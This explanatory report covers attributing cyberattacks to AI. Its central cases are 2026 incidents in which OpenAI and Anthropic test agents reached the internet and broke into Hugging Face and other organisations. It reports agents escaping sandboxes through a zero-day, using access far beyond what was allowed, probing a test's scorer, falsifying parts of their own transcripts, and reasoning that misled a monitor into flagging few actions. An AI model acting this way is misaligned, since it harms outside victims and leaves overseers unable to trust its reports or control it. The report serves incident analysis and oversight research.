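Nearly all the evidence from attackers' servers exists because somebody made a mistake, so the cases are a biased sample. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 groups use AI agents and 200 of them are highly skilled. If 10 per cent of the less skilled groups leave a server open but only 1 per cent of the skilled ones do, researchers will find 80 less skilled groups and 2 skilled ones. Skilled groups would make up about one in 40 of the groups found, compared with one in five of all groups.

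The bias may be milder than that, because skilled attackers can also be careless. VoidLink's developer was an expert, and two of CrowdStrike's four groups had built sophisticated software. But no one can measure the bias from the exposed servers alone. Check Point Research ended its second VoidLink post by asking how many other advanced pieces of malware were built with AI and left no trace of it.

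The choice of what to look for can also bias the findings. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) covers a Talos study of AI records that hackers had accidentally exposed, including prompt histories from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. In these records, hackers of all skill levels mostly used closed models, meaning models whose weights are private. That may be true of hackers in general, but Claude Code, Codex and Gemini come from companies that sell access to closed models. A collection with many histories from these tools would therefore show mostly closed models even if many other hackers, like the BOSSAI operator, were running models at home.

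Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) draws a bolder lesson from VoidLink and advises analysts to assume AI involvement in malware by default, even with no visible sign of it. This is sensible advice for deciding what to investigate. VoidLink does show that a lack of visible signs is weak evidence against AI, since there were none that Check Point's team recognised until the directory came to light. But one case can't show how common such malware is, and an analyst who writes "AI-assisted" in a report because of this default is reporting an assumption without evidence for it.

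## Could the victim tell which AI broke into Hugging Face?

Hugging Face, the AI hosting company, published its conclusions about a July 2026 intrusion while it still didn't know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it during an internal test. Investigators seldom learn whether they were right about an AI-assisted attack, but in this case they can compare what the victim worked out alone with what only the models' maker could supply.

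### What happened when

Most of the dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the statement and updates that OpenAI (2026) published from 21 July onward, and OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's internal systems |
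| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, with the model unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own research systems |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI reports that the agents also used accounts on four other services |
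| 26 August | Outside researchers publish a review of the agents' behaviour |

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit flaws in software. For the test, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, to measure the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got it by exploiting a zero-day flaw in another company's software. They went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material about the test.

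### What Hugging Face worked out

Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the intrusion from start to finish, carrying out many thousands of actions from a large number of short-lived computing environments. Hugging Face thought the system was built on an existing harness for security research (a harness is the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working). These conclusions were all correct or close to correct.

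Hugging Face published less evidence than its conclusions needed. It cited a log of more than 17,000 events but did not quote the log or explain which features pointed to an agent. The number of events is weaker evidence than it sounds. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of a later, fuller timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. An ordinary script could go much faster, and a few people working in shifts could match that rate.

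The content of the actions is better evidence. According to Fortune (2026), most of them failed, but together they gradually opened a way in. A program working through a fixed list doesn't build on its failures like that. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the timeline, noticed that the intruder only simulated cloud commands that could destroy something. A careful human might do the same, so this is weak evidence that the intruder was an AI agent.

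While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face also retrieved some of the agent's own logs, which most victims don't have, from an outside computer that the agent was using as a base. It then matched them with records from its own platform. The July disclosure was probably based on the same logs, since the two counts are so close. Investigators in the invented Harrow Freight case have only the server's records, so they would find it harder to tell an agent from a script.

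The log was too long to read by hand in a few days, so Hugging Face used AI to analyse it. It first tried leading models that companies sell over the internet. The companies' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, identified the blocked models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. GLM-5.2 analysed the log in hours and later helped to decipher most of the material that the agent had encrypted. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that the episode added to the dispute over open-weight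 models.

### What it could not work out

Hugging Face could not identify the model. It suggested that the attacker had either got around a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model without any. Both guesses were reasonable but wrong, because the models' developer was running them itself with the safeguards deliberately reduced. Classifiers of coding style can also go wrong when the true source is not among the options they consider.

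According to OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model did most of the work in the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. One GPT-5.6 agent repeated a step the research model had already carried out. Hugging Face could hardly have told the two models apart in its records, and nobody outside OpenAI had samples of the research model for comparison.

Hugging Face also could not tell that nobody had ordered the attack. Its disclosure referred to an "adversary", and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Schneier asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, which he thought would have been an international crisis. Nothing Hugging Face published on 16 July ruled out a Chinese company's model.

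Hugging Face's evidence contained clues to which AI was responsible. The only customer files the agents had opened were five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, an odd choice for a thief who wants money. The recovered logs included answers submitted to the test. The investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server, though OpenAI did not say in its report when Hugging Face noticed the name or how it interpreted it.

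Even if Hugging Face had spotted the server's name on the first day, the name would have been a poor basis for accusing OpenAI. The obvious conclusion would have been that OpenAI was another victim, and that the intruder had hijacked its server. This would have been partly correct, because the agents had taken over the server without OpenAI's permission.

### What OpenAI's records added

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a post by a programmer who writes about AI, describes this as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

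The shared credential alone could have been a coincidence, because the agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the public internet, where any other intruder could have found them. But Hugging Face then reported that it had also found OpenAI's server name and the same storage account. Three matches between two separate investigations are very hard to explain by chance.

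After that, the two companies' accounts were no longer independent. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's fuller timeline, so agreement between the later documents is weaker evidence than agreement between OpenAI's account and what Hugging Face wrote on 16 July.

OpenAI could also explain the motive, because it held the agents' written reasoning. Both companies concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, partly disagreed in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They found that roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack and seemed mainly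 to want to know how the automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face had records of which files the agents took, but couldn't determine the motive from them.

The transcripts are also imperfect evidence. METR warned that its data was missing a small part of the activity, and that it had relied on "often-unreliable AI agents" to read most of the rest. Some of OpenAI's agents had also falsified small parts of their own transcripts.

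OpenAI reported more intrusions as it searched further. Its first statement described only one outside victim, Hugging Face. A week later it reported that during the same incident, the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. Agents in other tests had entered a few more accounts. The August report added that in May, agents in an unrelated experiment had used six exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's site and run a small program there. OpenAI found no link between this and the July intrusion. Hugging Face's disclosure did not mention the May activity.

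### Ten days to tell the victim

James wrote in the headline, citing another report, that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face. Ten days is the time from 11 July, when the weekend of the attack began, to the public statement on 21 July. OpenAI says it told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found evidence of its own role. If so, nearly all of the delay was the time OpenAI took to discover that role.

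The alert on 19 July was about agents moving through OpenAI's own research systems, and OpenAI wrote that this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The company found the attack by working backwards from a different problem. Its first statement gave a more flattering impression, saying that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally".

Staff had seen earlier warnings. On 27 June, they traced a monitoring alert to agents taking ExploitGym but decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that somebody had gained administrator control of a server used in the test. They took the server offline and blocked the weak points they knew of. Security testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

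OpenAI therefore had recent records of its own security-testing agents taking over a server when it wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether it was a victim. The report says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not clearly understood the significance of the agents' communication with one another, and it concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. This admission is embarrassing, so it is probably true, though it may be incomplete. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for who knew what on 17 July, because METR's review did not cover the company's handling of the incident.

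Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, did not accuse OpenAI of hiding anything. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quoted Delangue as strongly believing there was "no malicious intent". The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards. In a quotation in OpenAI's announcement, Delangue also argued for openness, writing that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". METR praised OpenAI for letting outside researchers in early and hoped that others would follow. OpenAI kept the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed.

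### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In six runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

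By the time of the post, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything to investigate. Without Anthropic's search, the incidents might never have come to light. Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed the attack on it but could not identify the model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) reports that the search missed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January 2026. The July post had dated the earliest incidents to April. An AI agent had chosen which transcripts to review and missed a set in which the AI also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while collecting transcripts to give to METR for an independent review.

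Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Finding all four again is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also found that what a model writes can mislead an AI reviewer. It tested one of its routine monitors on the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The monitor accepted that explanation, so it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half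 of them.

The people reading the transcripts had the same problem. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, the company withdrew that claim as too strong. It had relied on what Claude said it believed, and transcripts are good evidence of what a model did but poor evidence of why. Further experiments suggested that Mythos 5 had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real.

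When an AI company searches its records and finds nothing, that is evidence that its model was not involved, but it does not rule the model out. Suppose there is an even chance that a company's model took part in an attack, and that the company's search would find three out of four real cases, as Anthropic's first search did with the four known incidents. An empty search then lowers the probability that the model took part from 50 to 20 per cent.

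Searches of customers' accounts should do worse than Anthropic's search of its own tests, where it knew who was running the model and had the transcripts. It may not have transcripts for a customer. A company's search can also leave out tests that outsiders run. Anthropic's September assessment did not include another incident involving Mythos 5, which the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing.

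### Was it a publicity stunt?

Some people did not believe that the Hugging Face attack was an accident. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quoted a social media user who called the story "basically a marketing pitch for their models". The suspicion has some basis, since OpenAI's announcement advertised "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, also benefited from a story in which one of them proved crucial. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed having a fiancé at Anthropic, dismissed the theory as ridiculous.

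The order of events is the best evidence against the idea that the intrusion was a publicity stunt. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and went to law enforcement before OpenAI had said anything. A stunt would mean either that Hugging Face took part and made a false report of a crime, or that OpenAI deliberately broke into another company for publicity and then admitted it.

OpenAI also had a lot to lose. Schneier asked why the United States was not charging the company under its computer-crime law. Platformer reported that safety experts thought the incident had crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A company inventing a story to impress investors probably wouldn't include a test that its staff chose not to stop.

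Several outsiders have confirmed parts of the account. JFrog, which makes the software that the agents escaped through, confirmed the flaw, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that the release notes for a new version credited OpenAI with reporting eight flaws. This shows that the flaws were real, but not that agents used them to reach Hugging Face. METR reviewed the attack itself. It took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, so in principle it could have forged them, but it would be a huge job to forge more than a thousand extremely long transcripts that agree with one another, with 70,000 messages and with Hugging Face's records.

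People who follow the subject also needed less evidence to believe OpenAI, because the claim was not very surprising to them. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, wrote for the research group Epoch AI that expert assessments and test results had already led it to expect that the best models could carry out such an attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, wrote that the academics who built the ExploitGym test had reported in May that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 157 of the test's 898 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120.

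It is harder to dismiss a weaker version of the theory, in which the attack was a real accident but OpenAI described it in a way that made its models sound impressive and its own mistakes sound minor. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, recommends separating what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted, and what Hugging Face confirmed. OpenAI's first statement said much more about the models' abilities than about the system around them. The warnings from June and early July became public only in August.

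## Can the evidence be planted?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not trying to look like anyone else, yet Hugging Face still guessed wrong about where they came from. Some human attackers mislead investigators on purpose by planting evidence that puts the blame on someone or something else, which is called a false flag.

The simplest false flag is to attack under a false name. According to Fortune (2020), hackers with suspected links to the Russian government posed as an activist group called CyberBerkut in 2014 while attacking NATO and the Ukrainian government. A year later, suspected Russian hackers calling themselves the "Cyber Caliphate" took a French television network off the air. In 2018, attackers went further and forged a technical clue inside their malware.

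### The forged header in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Some researchers soon noticed that it resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

The most striking similarity was in the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools write into most Windows programs. It lists the tools that built the program and how many parts each one produced. According to Securelist, the research blog of the security company Kaspersky, the file-wiping component of Olympic Destroyer had a Rich header identical to one in malware from Bluenoroff, an offshoot of Lazarus. Identical headers normally mean that someone built both programs in the same environment.

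Kaspersky's analysts found the match on 13 February but thought it "too good to be true". Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* adds that the attackers' motives and methods, which its researchers had studied on site in South Korea, did not fit Lazarus either. So the analysts checked the header against the rest of the program. The header listed the parts of a small program made with Visual Studio 6, from 1998. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist then, and its start-up code was of a kind only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the analysts built a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools, its header was completely different. Someone must have copied the old header from Bluenoroff's malware.

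They also found a second copy of the wiper, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on the Pyeongchang hotels. It shut down the computer without a delay, and its header looked genuine. The attackers were probably in a hurry and forgot to add the fake one.

Talos also reported that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a Chinese group, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. The malware also contained unused pieces of a public exploit that an earlier attack, NotPetya, had used. Talos thought these were probably planted to mislead analysts, though they could also have been left over from an abandoned feature. Talos concluded that malware samples alone could not show who was responsible.

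Investigators can show that evidence was forged without learning who forged it. In 2018 Kaspersky still called the attribution of Olympic Destroyer an open question, though it noted that the attackers had used a VPN service and a hosting company previously linked to Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) announced charges against officers of Unit 74455 of Russian military intelligence, known as Sandworm, and accused two of them of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the indictment accused the hackers of making the code look like Lazarus's. If the charges are right, Kaspersky's clue pointed to the wrong group, though Sofacy belongs to the same intelligence service as Sandworm.

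The header also shows how forgery limits the strength of a clue as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clue appears in half of one group's attacks and, by coincidence, in one in 1,000 attacks by anyone else. Its likelihood ratio is then 500. If one in 50 of the other attackers plants the clue deliberately, it appears in about 2.1 per cent of their attacks, and the ratio falls to about 24. Making the clue more distinctive barely helps, because the ratio cannot rise above 25 while one in 50 forges it.

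### Disguises since then

The attackers behind WhisperGate, the January 2022 operation against Ukrainian government systems, posed as Polish hackers. According to Adamov and Carlsson, they left messages in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish on government websites. The disguise doesn't seem to have misled the security companies. They disagreed over which Russian unit was responsible because the groups had real similarities. Later evidence included SaintBot, malware associated with the group now identified as Unit 29155, which investigators found among the files the attackers had stored on the chat service Discord.

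Adamov and Carlsson also asked ChatGPT to name the attackers from a list of technical indicators. It put Sandworm first with a likelihood of 80 per cent and gave four other groups between 55 and 70 per cent, for a total of 330 per cent. One reason it gave was that others had already linked WhisperGate to Sandworm. An AI can therefore appear to confirm an earlier attribution that was wrong, whether through an honest mistake or a false flag. The model did better when the researchers gave it more intelligence about the groups.

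*Muddying the Tracks* (2026), a report by the security company Rapid7, describes a more elaborate disguise. Intruders posed as part of Chaos, a criminal operation that rents out ransomware, malware that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment. They persuaded employees to share their screens over Microsoft Teams, collected passwords, stole data and demanded money. The data later appeared on Chaos's website. But the attackers never encrypted any files, and the ransom note they told the victim to look for did not exist.

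Rapid7 linked the intrusion with moderate confidence to MuddyWater, a group that works for Iran's intelligence ministry. The best evidence was a code-signing certificate, a digital credential that identifies a program's publisher. Other researchers had tied this certificate to MuddyWater's malware. One of the servers also had a known link to the group. The missing encryption is weaker evidence, since many criminals now steal data without encrypting it. MuddyWater's hackers may also have really signed up as Chaos affiliates, which would make the disguise partly true.

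People have also suspected Russia of the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover because there was no ransom demand. Muncaster (2026), in *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*, quoted a former FBI official who argued that the attackers had disguised sabotage as crime. But the company's security chief at the time said the attackers made contact within a day, asking the company not to involve the police, and that staff never replied. Ransomware gangs often name a price only once the victim starts talking, so the lack of a demand is weaker evidence of sabotage than it seems.

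### What AI changes

AI agents may make different groups' habits look alike. They could also make one attacker look different from one victim to the next, according to Conscia's *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder*, a post by the IT services company's head of threat intelligence. An operator could also tell an agent to imitate another group. Conscia gives no example of this, so it is a prediction. If it is right, a resemblance between two attacks will be weaker evidence that the same people were behind both.

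Language is becoming a weaker clue too. Check Point Research's *Sicarii Ransomware* (2026) examined a criminal group that claimed to be Israeli and whose malware would not run on Israeli computers. Its operators wrote fluent English and Russian, but their Hebrew contained spelling mistakes and literal translations of English idioms. One operator reappeared on the same Telegram account as "Isaac", supposedly an Israeli colleague. Isaac's Hebrew also read like machine translation, but when challenged he insisted that he spoke the language. Check Point Research doubted the group's story but could not establish who was behind it. A good language model could have removed most of those mistakes. Errors can still expose a false identity, but fluent Hebrew no longer shows that the writer speaks the language.

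Signs of AI authorship are just as easy to copy. According to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), the security company Huntress judged a script to be AI-generated partly because of its placeholder server name and brightly coloured output. The script's title described it as "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED". Anyone could add these features to a script. Analysts could detect the forged Rich header because a real header has to match the program it belongs to. A chatty title or a tutorial-style comment fits any program, so analysts may find no contradiction. Such signs are therefore much less useful when somebody had a reason to fake them.

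An attacker might pass off human work as a model's to hide a personal style or to embarrass an AI company. A government might do it to claim that an agent had acted without orders, which has been a believable excuse since the Hugging Face intrusion. Talos warned in 2018 that a country could deny an attack by citing other people's false attributions, and a country could use a false story about a runaway AI in the same way.

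This kind of forgery is less likely because models are cheap and easy to use, so the simplest way to make an attack look AI-assisted is to use AI. The claim that a model was involved would then be true, and the deception would be about something else, such as how much the model did, which model it was or who gave the orders.

AI companies' logs are harder to forge, but they can point to the wrong customer when an attacker uses a stolen or resold account. The activist in Anthropic's September 2026 report, for example, used only stolen keys. An attacker could also choose a key to frame its owner.

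No one is publicly known to have planted signs of AI use to make a human attack look like an AI attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful forgery would be recorded as a genuine AI attack.

### False claims without forgery

People can also mislead investigators without planting anything. In October 2026 hackers tampered with refrigeration systems at about 700 French supermarkets, and a second wave of attacks hit other European countries in early November. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) reports that two pro-Russian groups published a video on 4 November claiming responsibility. Every detail in the video was already public, so anyone who followed the news could have made the same claim.

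Five days later France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. This surprised Uren (2026), who wrote in *Iranian Hacks With Russian Characteristics* that the attacks "felt very Russian". Martin (2026), in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, noted that the French report did not cover the November attacks, so both claims could be partly true. DomainTools Investigations wrote that neither had been independently verified.

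Criminals have similar reasons to boast about AI, since it makes them sound more capable to victims and potential customers. The sellers of Xanthorox, for example, passed off other companies' models as their own. Sellers can also offer forged files as leaked weights. A boast is more credible if it includes a detail that only the attackers could have known, such as an unpublished command from the victim's logs. The forum post about Harrow Freight, the invented company, contained no such detail.

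A victim may find it more comfortable to blame an AI than to admit that it never changed a password. In one case, DomainTools Investigations found that refrigeration systems were reachable from the internet with default passwords and settings, and called the attack method "trivial". Nobody blamed AI in that case, but a company with similar failings would have an obvious reason to. Even if the claim were true, it might not be much of an excuse, since an ordinary hacker could have got in just as easily. This motive is a reason to ask a victim for evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular victim has lied.

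Companies that sell AI defences benefit when customers fear AI attacks. They can encourage that fear without making anything up, because the phrase "AI attack" is so broad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor would use the phrase for 90 per cent of attacks that a model mostly ran and for 45 per cent of attacks in which a model only helped with a script. The vendor's use of the phrase then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it should only double the odds that a model mostly ran the attack. A second vendor repeating the first one's account adds almost no evidence.

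### What is hardest to fake

Evidence is difficult to fake convincingly if investigators look at more than one kind. The hackers behind Olympic Destroyer faked a header but left the rest of the program unchanged, and they forgot to include the fake header in a later copy. MuddyWater's hackers, if Rapid7 is right, used a criminal brand but kept their old certificate. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

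| Evidence | What a forger would need |
|---|---|
| Claim of responsibility | An anonymous account |
| Comments, style or foreign words in code | A few minutes, or a model |
| Transcript on an attacker's server | Commands, results and times that agree with the victim's records |
| Known server or signing certificate | Control of the server, or the ability to sign with that certificate |
| Session in an AI company's logs | A real session at the right time, or access to the company's systems |

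The French evidence against Iran included several of these kinds. *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) lists Farsi words, internet addresses linked to Iran and methods similar to the unit's earlier campaigns. Anyone could plant the Farsi words, and attackers can route their traffic through another country. Martin also mentions infrastructure that the attackers had used to scout other industrial equipment. That would be harder to fake, because a forger would have had to prepare it before the attack.

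A state may be willing to put in the extra effort. According to Coda Story, British and American intelligence agencies reported that the Russian group Turla had used Iranian hacking methods against targets in 35 countries and succeeded in at least 20. If attackers take over another group's real tools and servers, the traces they leave are genuine, and checks like Kaspersky's may find no contradictions.

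Agreement between records held by separate parties is the hardest evidence to fake. In the Harrow Freight case, a forger would need a session in an AI company's logs that matched 4,000 commands in Harrow's logs, in the right order and at the right times. Running the attack through the model would be easier than faking that match. The AI company could alter its own logs, but it would need Harrow's records to make the two sets match.

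## How have claims of leaked AI models been settled?

In the invented Harrow Freight case, an anonymous forum post claimed that an unreleased AI model had run the attack and that the model's weights had leaked. Several real leak claims since 2023 were settled within days, because either the company admitted the leak or outsiders could examine what had leaked. Two claims from 2026 remain unsettled.

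### Four kinds of leak

Outsiders may get hold of a document about a model, the source code of the software around it, access to the model, or its weights. A document may be unfinished or wrong. Source code lets them study or copy a product, but they still need a model to run it with. The company can cut off access to its model, but it can't take back leaked weights.

Headlines often blur these differences. In March 2026 a journalist found a draft announcement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and in April Bloomberg reported that a group was using the model without permission. Either story could fairly have been headlined "Mythos leaks". Fortune (2026) wrote in April that "the model was leaked", although it described a group that had got in with the help of a contractor's access. There is no public evidence that Mythos's weights have leaked.

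| Case | What outsiders had | Evidence for the claim | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Files to download | The files themselves; Meta did not deny it | Days |
| "miqu", 2024 | Weights | Files to download | Mistral's chief executive acknowledged it | About three days |
| Mythos draft, March 2026 | A document | Files on Anthropic's own system | Anthropic confirmed it | Same day |
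| Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code | Code in Anthropic's own release | Anthropic confirmed it; anyone could inspect the code | Same day |
| Mythos access, April 2026 | Access | Screenshots and a live demonstration | Nothing public; Anthropic said it was investigating | Still open |
| "Oceanus", June 2026 | Access, allegedly through a reseller | A model name and unsourced reports | Nothing | Still open |

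### Two earlier weight leaks

In February 2023, Meta announced its LLaMA language models and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the anonymous message board 4chan. Anyone could download and run them, and researchers with approved copies could compare them with their own. By the time Meta commented, hardly anyone needed it to confirm the leak. It did not do so directly, but told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

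The second case was harder to check because no outsider had an approved copy. In late January 2024, an unknown user posted a model named "miqu" on Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral offered only as an online service. But someone could have produced the same resemblance by training another model on Mistral Medium's answers.

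About three days later, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked the model. He described it as a compressed, watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. The users were therefore right that the model came from Mistral, but those who thought it was the current Mistral Medium were probably wrong.

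### The Mythos announcement

*Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 26 March 2026) reported that anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve unpublished files from the system behind Anthropic's website. The system made every uploaded file public unless staff changed a setting. Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, assessed the material for Fortune and counted almost 3,000 files that Anthropic had not published on its news or research pages. One was a draft blog post announcing Mythos.

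The draft's location was strong evidence that it was genuine, because a forger would have needed to put it on Anthropic's own system. The draft was also structured as a web page, with headings and a publication date. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, reviewed the documents too. According to Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), Paz and Pauwels each found them separately, while Quartz wrote that both had assessed them at Fortune's request. Separate discoveries would be slightly better evidence because they would rule out a mistake or a trick at Fortune.

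Anthropic closed the system to the public after Fortune contacted it that day, and blamed "human error" for the exposure. Nobody could then repeat the check, but that no longer mattered much because Anthropic had admitted the exposure. The company also said it was testing a new model, which it called "a step change" and its most capable so far.

Anthropic did not confirm everything in the draft. It described the files as "early drafts of content considered for publication", and in its statements to Fortune it did not repeat the draft's most dramatic claim, that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". A genuine document can contain exaggerated claims, especially an unfinished advertisement. In the ExploitGym results from May, Mythos had a clear but not huge lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though a March draft could not have accounted for later rivals.

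Investors reacted to the draft the next day. CNBC, which thinkingaides quoted in *Threat Inflation*, reported that an exchange-traded fund of cybersecurity companies lost 4.5 per cent. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each fell about 6 per cent, and Tenable fell 9 per cent. ShareCompare (2026) gave similar figures for the same afternoon and reported that the investment bank Berenberg expected only "incremental advances" from the model. The falls are evidence that investors took the draft seriously, but not that it was accurate, because investors had seen no more of the model than anyone else.

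### Claude Code and the fake confession

Five days after the Mythos story, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company put the original code on NPM, a site where developers share software, when it meant to upload only the finished version. The leak included about 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026) reported that a post on X linking to the code received more than 30 million views.

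The leak included only the code of the harness around Claude, not the weights of any Claude model. Nolan pointed out that developers could use this code to make their own versions of the harness. If they do, a program on an attacker's server that looks like Claude Code will be slightly weaker evidence that the attacker used Claude.

Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day, 31 March, and called it a packaging mistake and "not a security breach". Thompson (2026), in *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code Was NOT An April Fools'*, traced the later claim that it was all an April Fools' joke to social media posts from 2 April. The posts included a screenshot of a fake Anthropic blog post titled "We Leaked Nothing", in which the company supposedly admitted that it had planted the 3,000 files, invented Mythos and written a bogus version of Claude Code to fool reporters.

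Thompson, who works for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, could not find a source for the text and emailed Anthropic, which replied the same day that the leak was real and accidental. Better evidence than the company's word was a legal notice Anthropic had sent to GitHub, a site that hosts code, demanding the removal of copies. PCMag reported the notice on 1 April, before the hoax claim spread. The sender of such a notice must state under penalty of perjury that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner, so a company would be unlikely to send one as part of a joke.

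The fake was clever because it imitated the evidence people were waiting for, a statement from the company. The date made it more believable, as did the idea that a company known for caution was unlikely to make two such mistakes in a week. But Nolan noted that an early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source code in February 2025, so another accident was not so surprising.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos

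Anthropic began its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the first day. Bloomberg's source was an unnamed person who feared reprisals. A longer extract on beSpacific, under the same title, adds that the person supplied screenshots and gave a live demonstration, and that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes.

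According to Fortune, one member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

A live demonstration is harder to fake than a screenshot, especially if the reporter chooses the questions. It is still not conclusive, because an outsider can't easily tell a new model from a relabeled older one by watching it answer. The story is more believable because the group reportedly got in through a common weakness. Later articles relied on Bloomberg's report, so they add little evidence.

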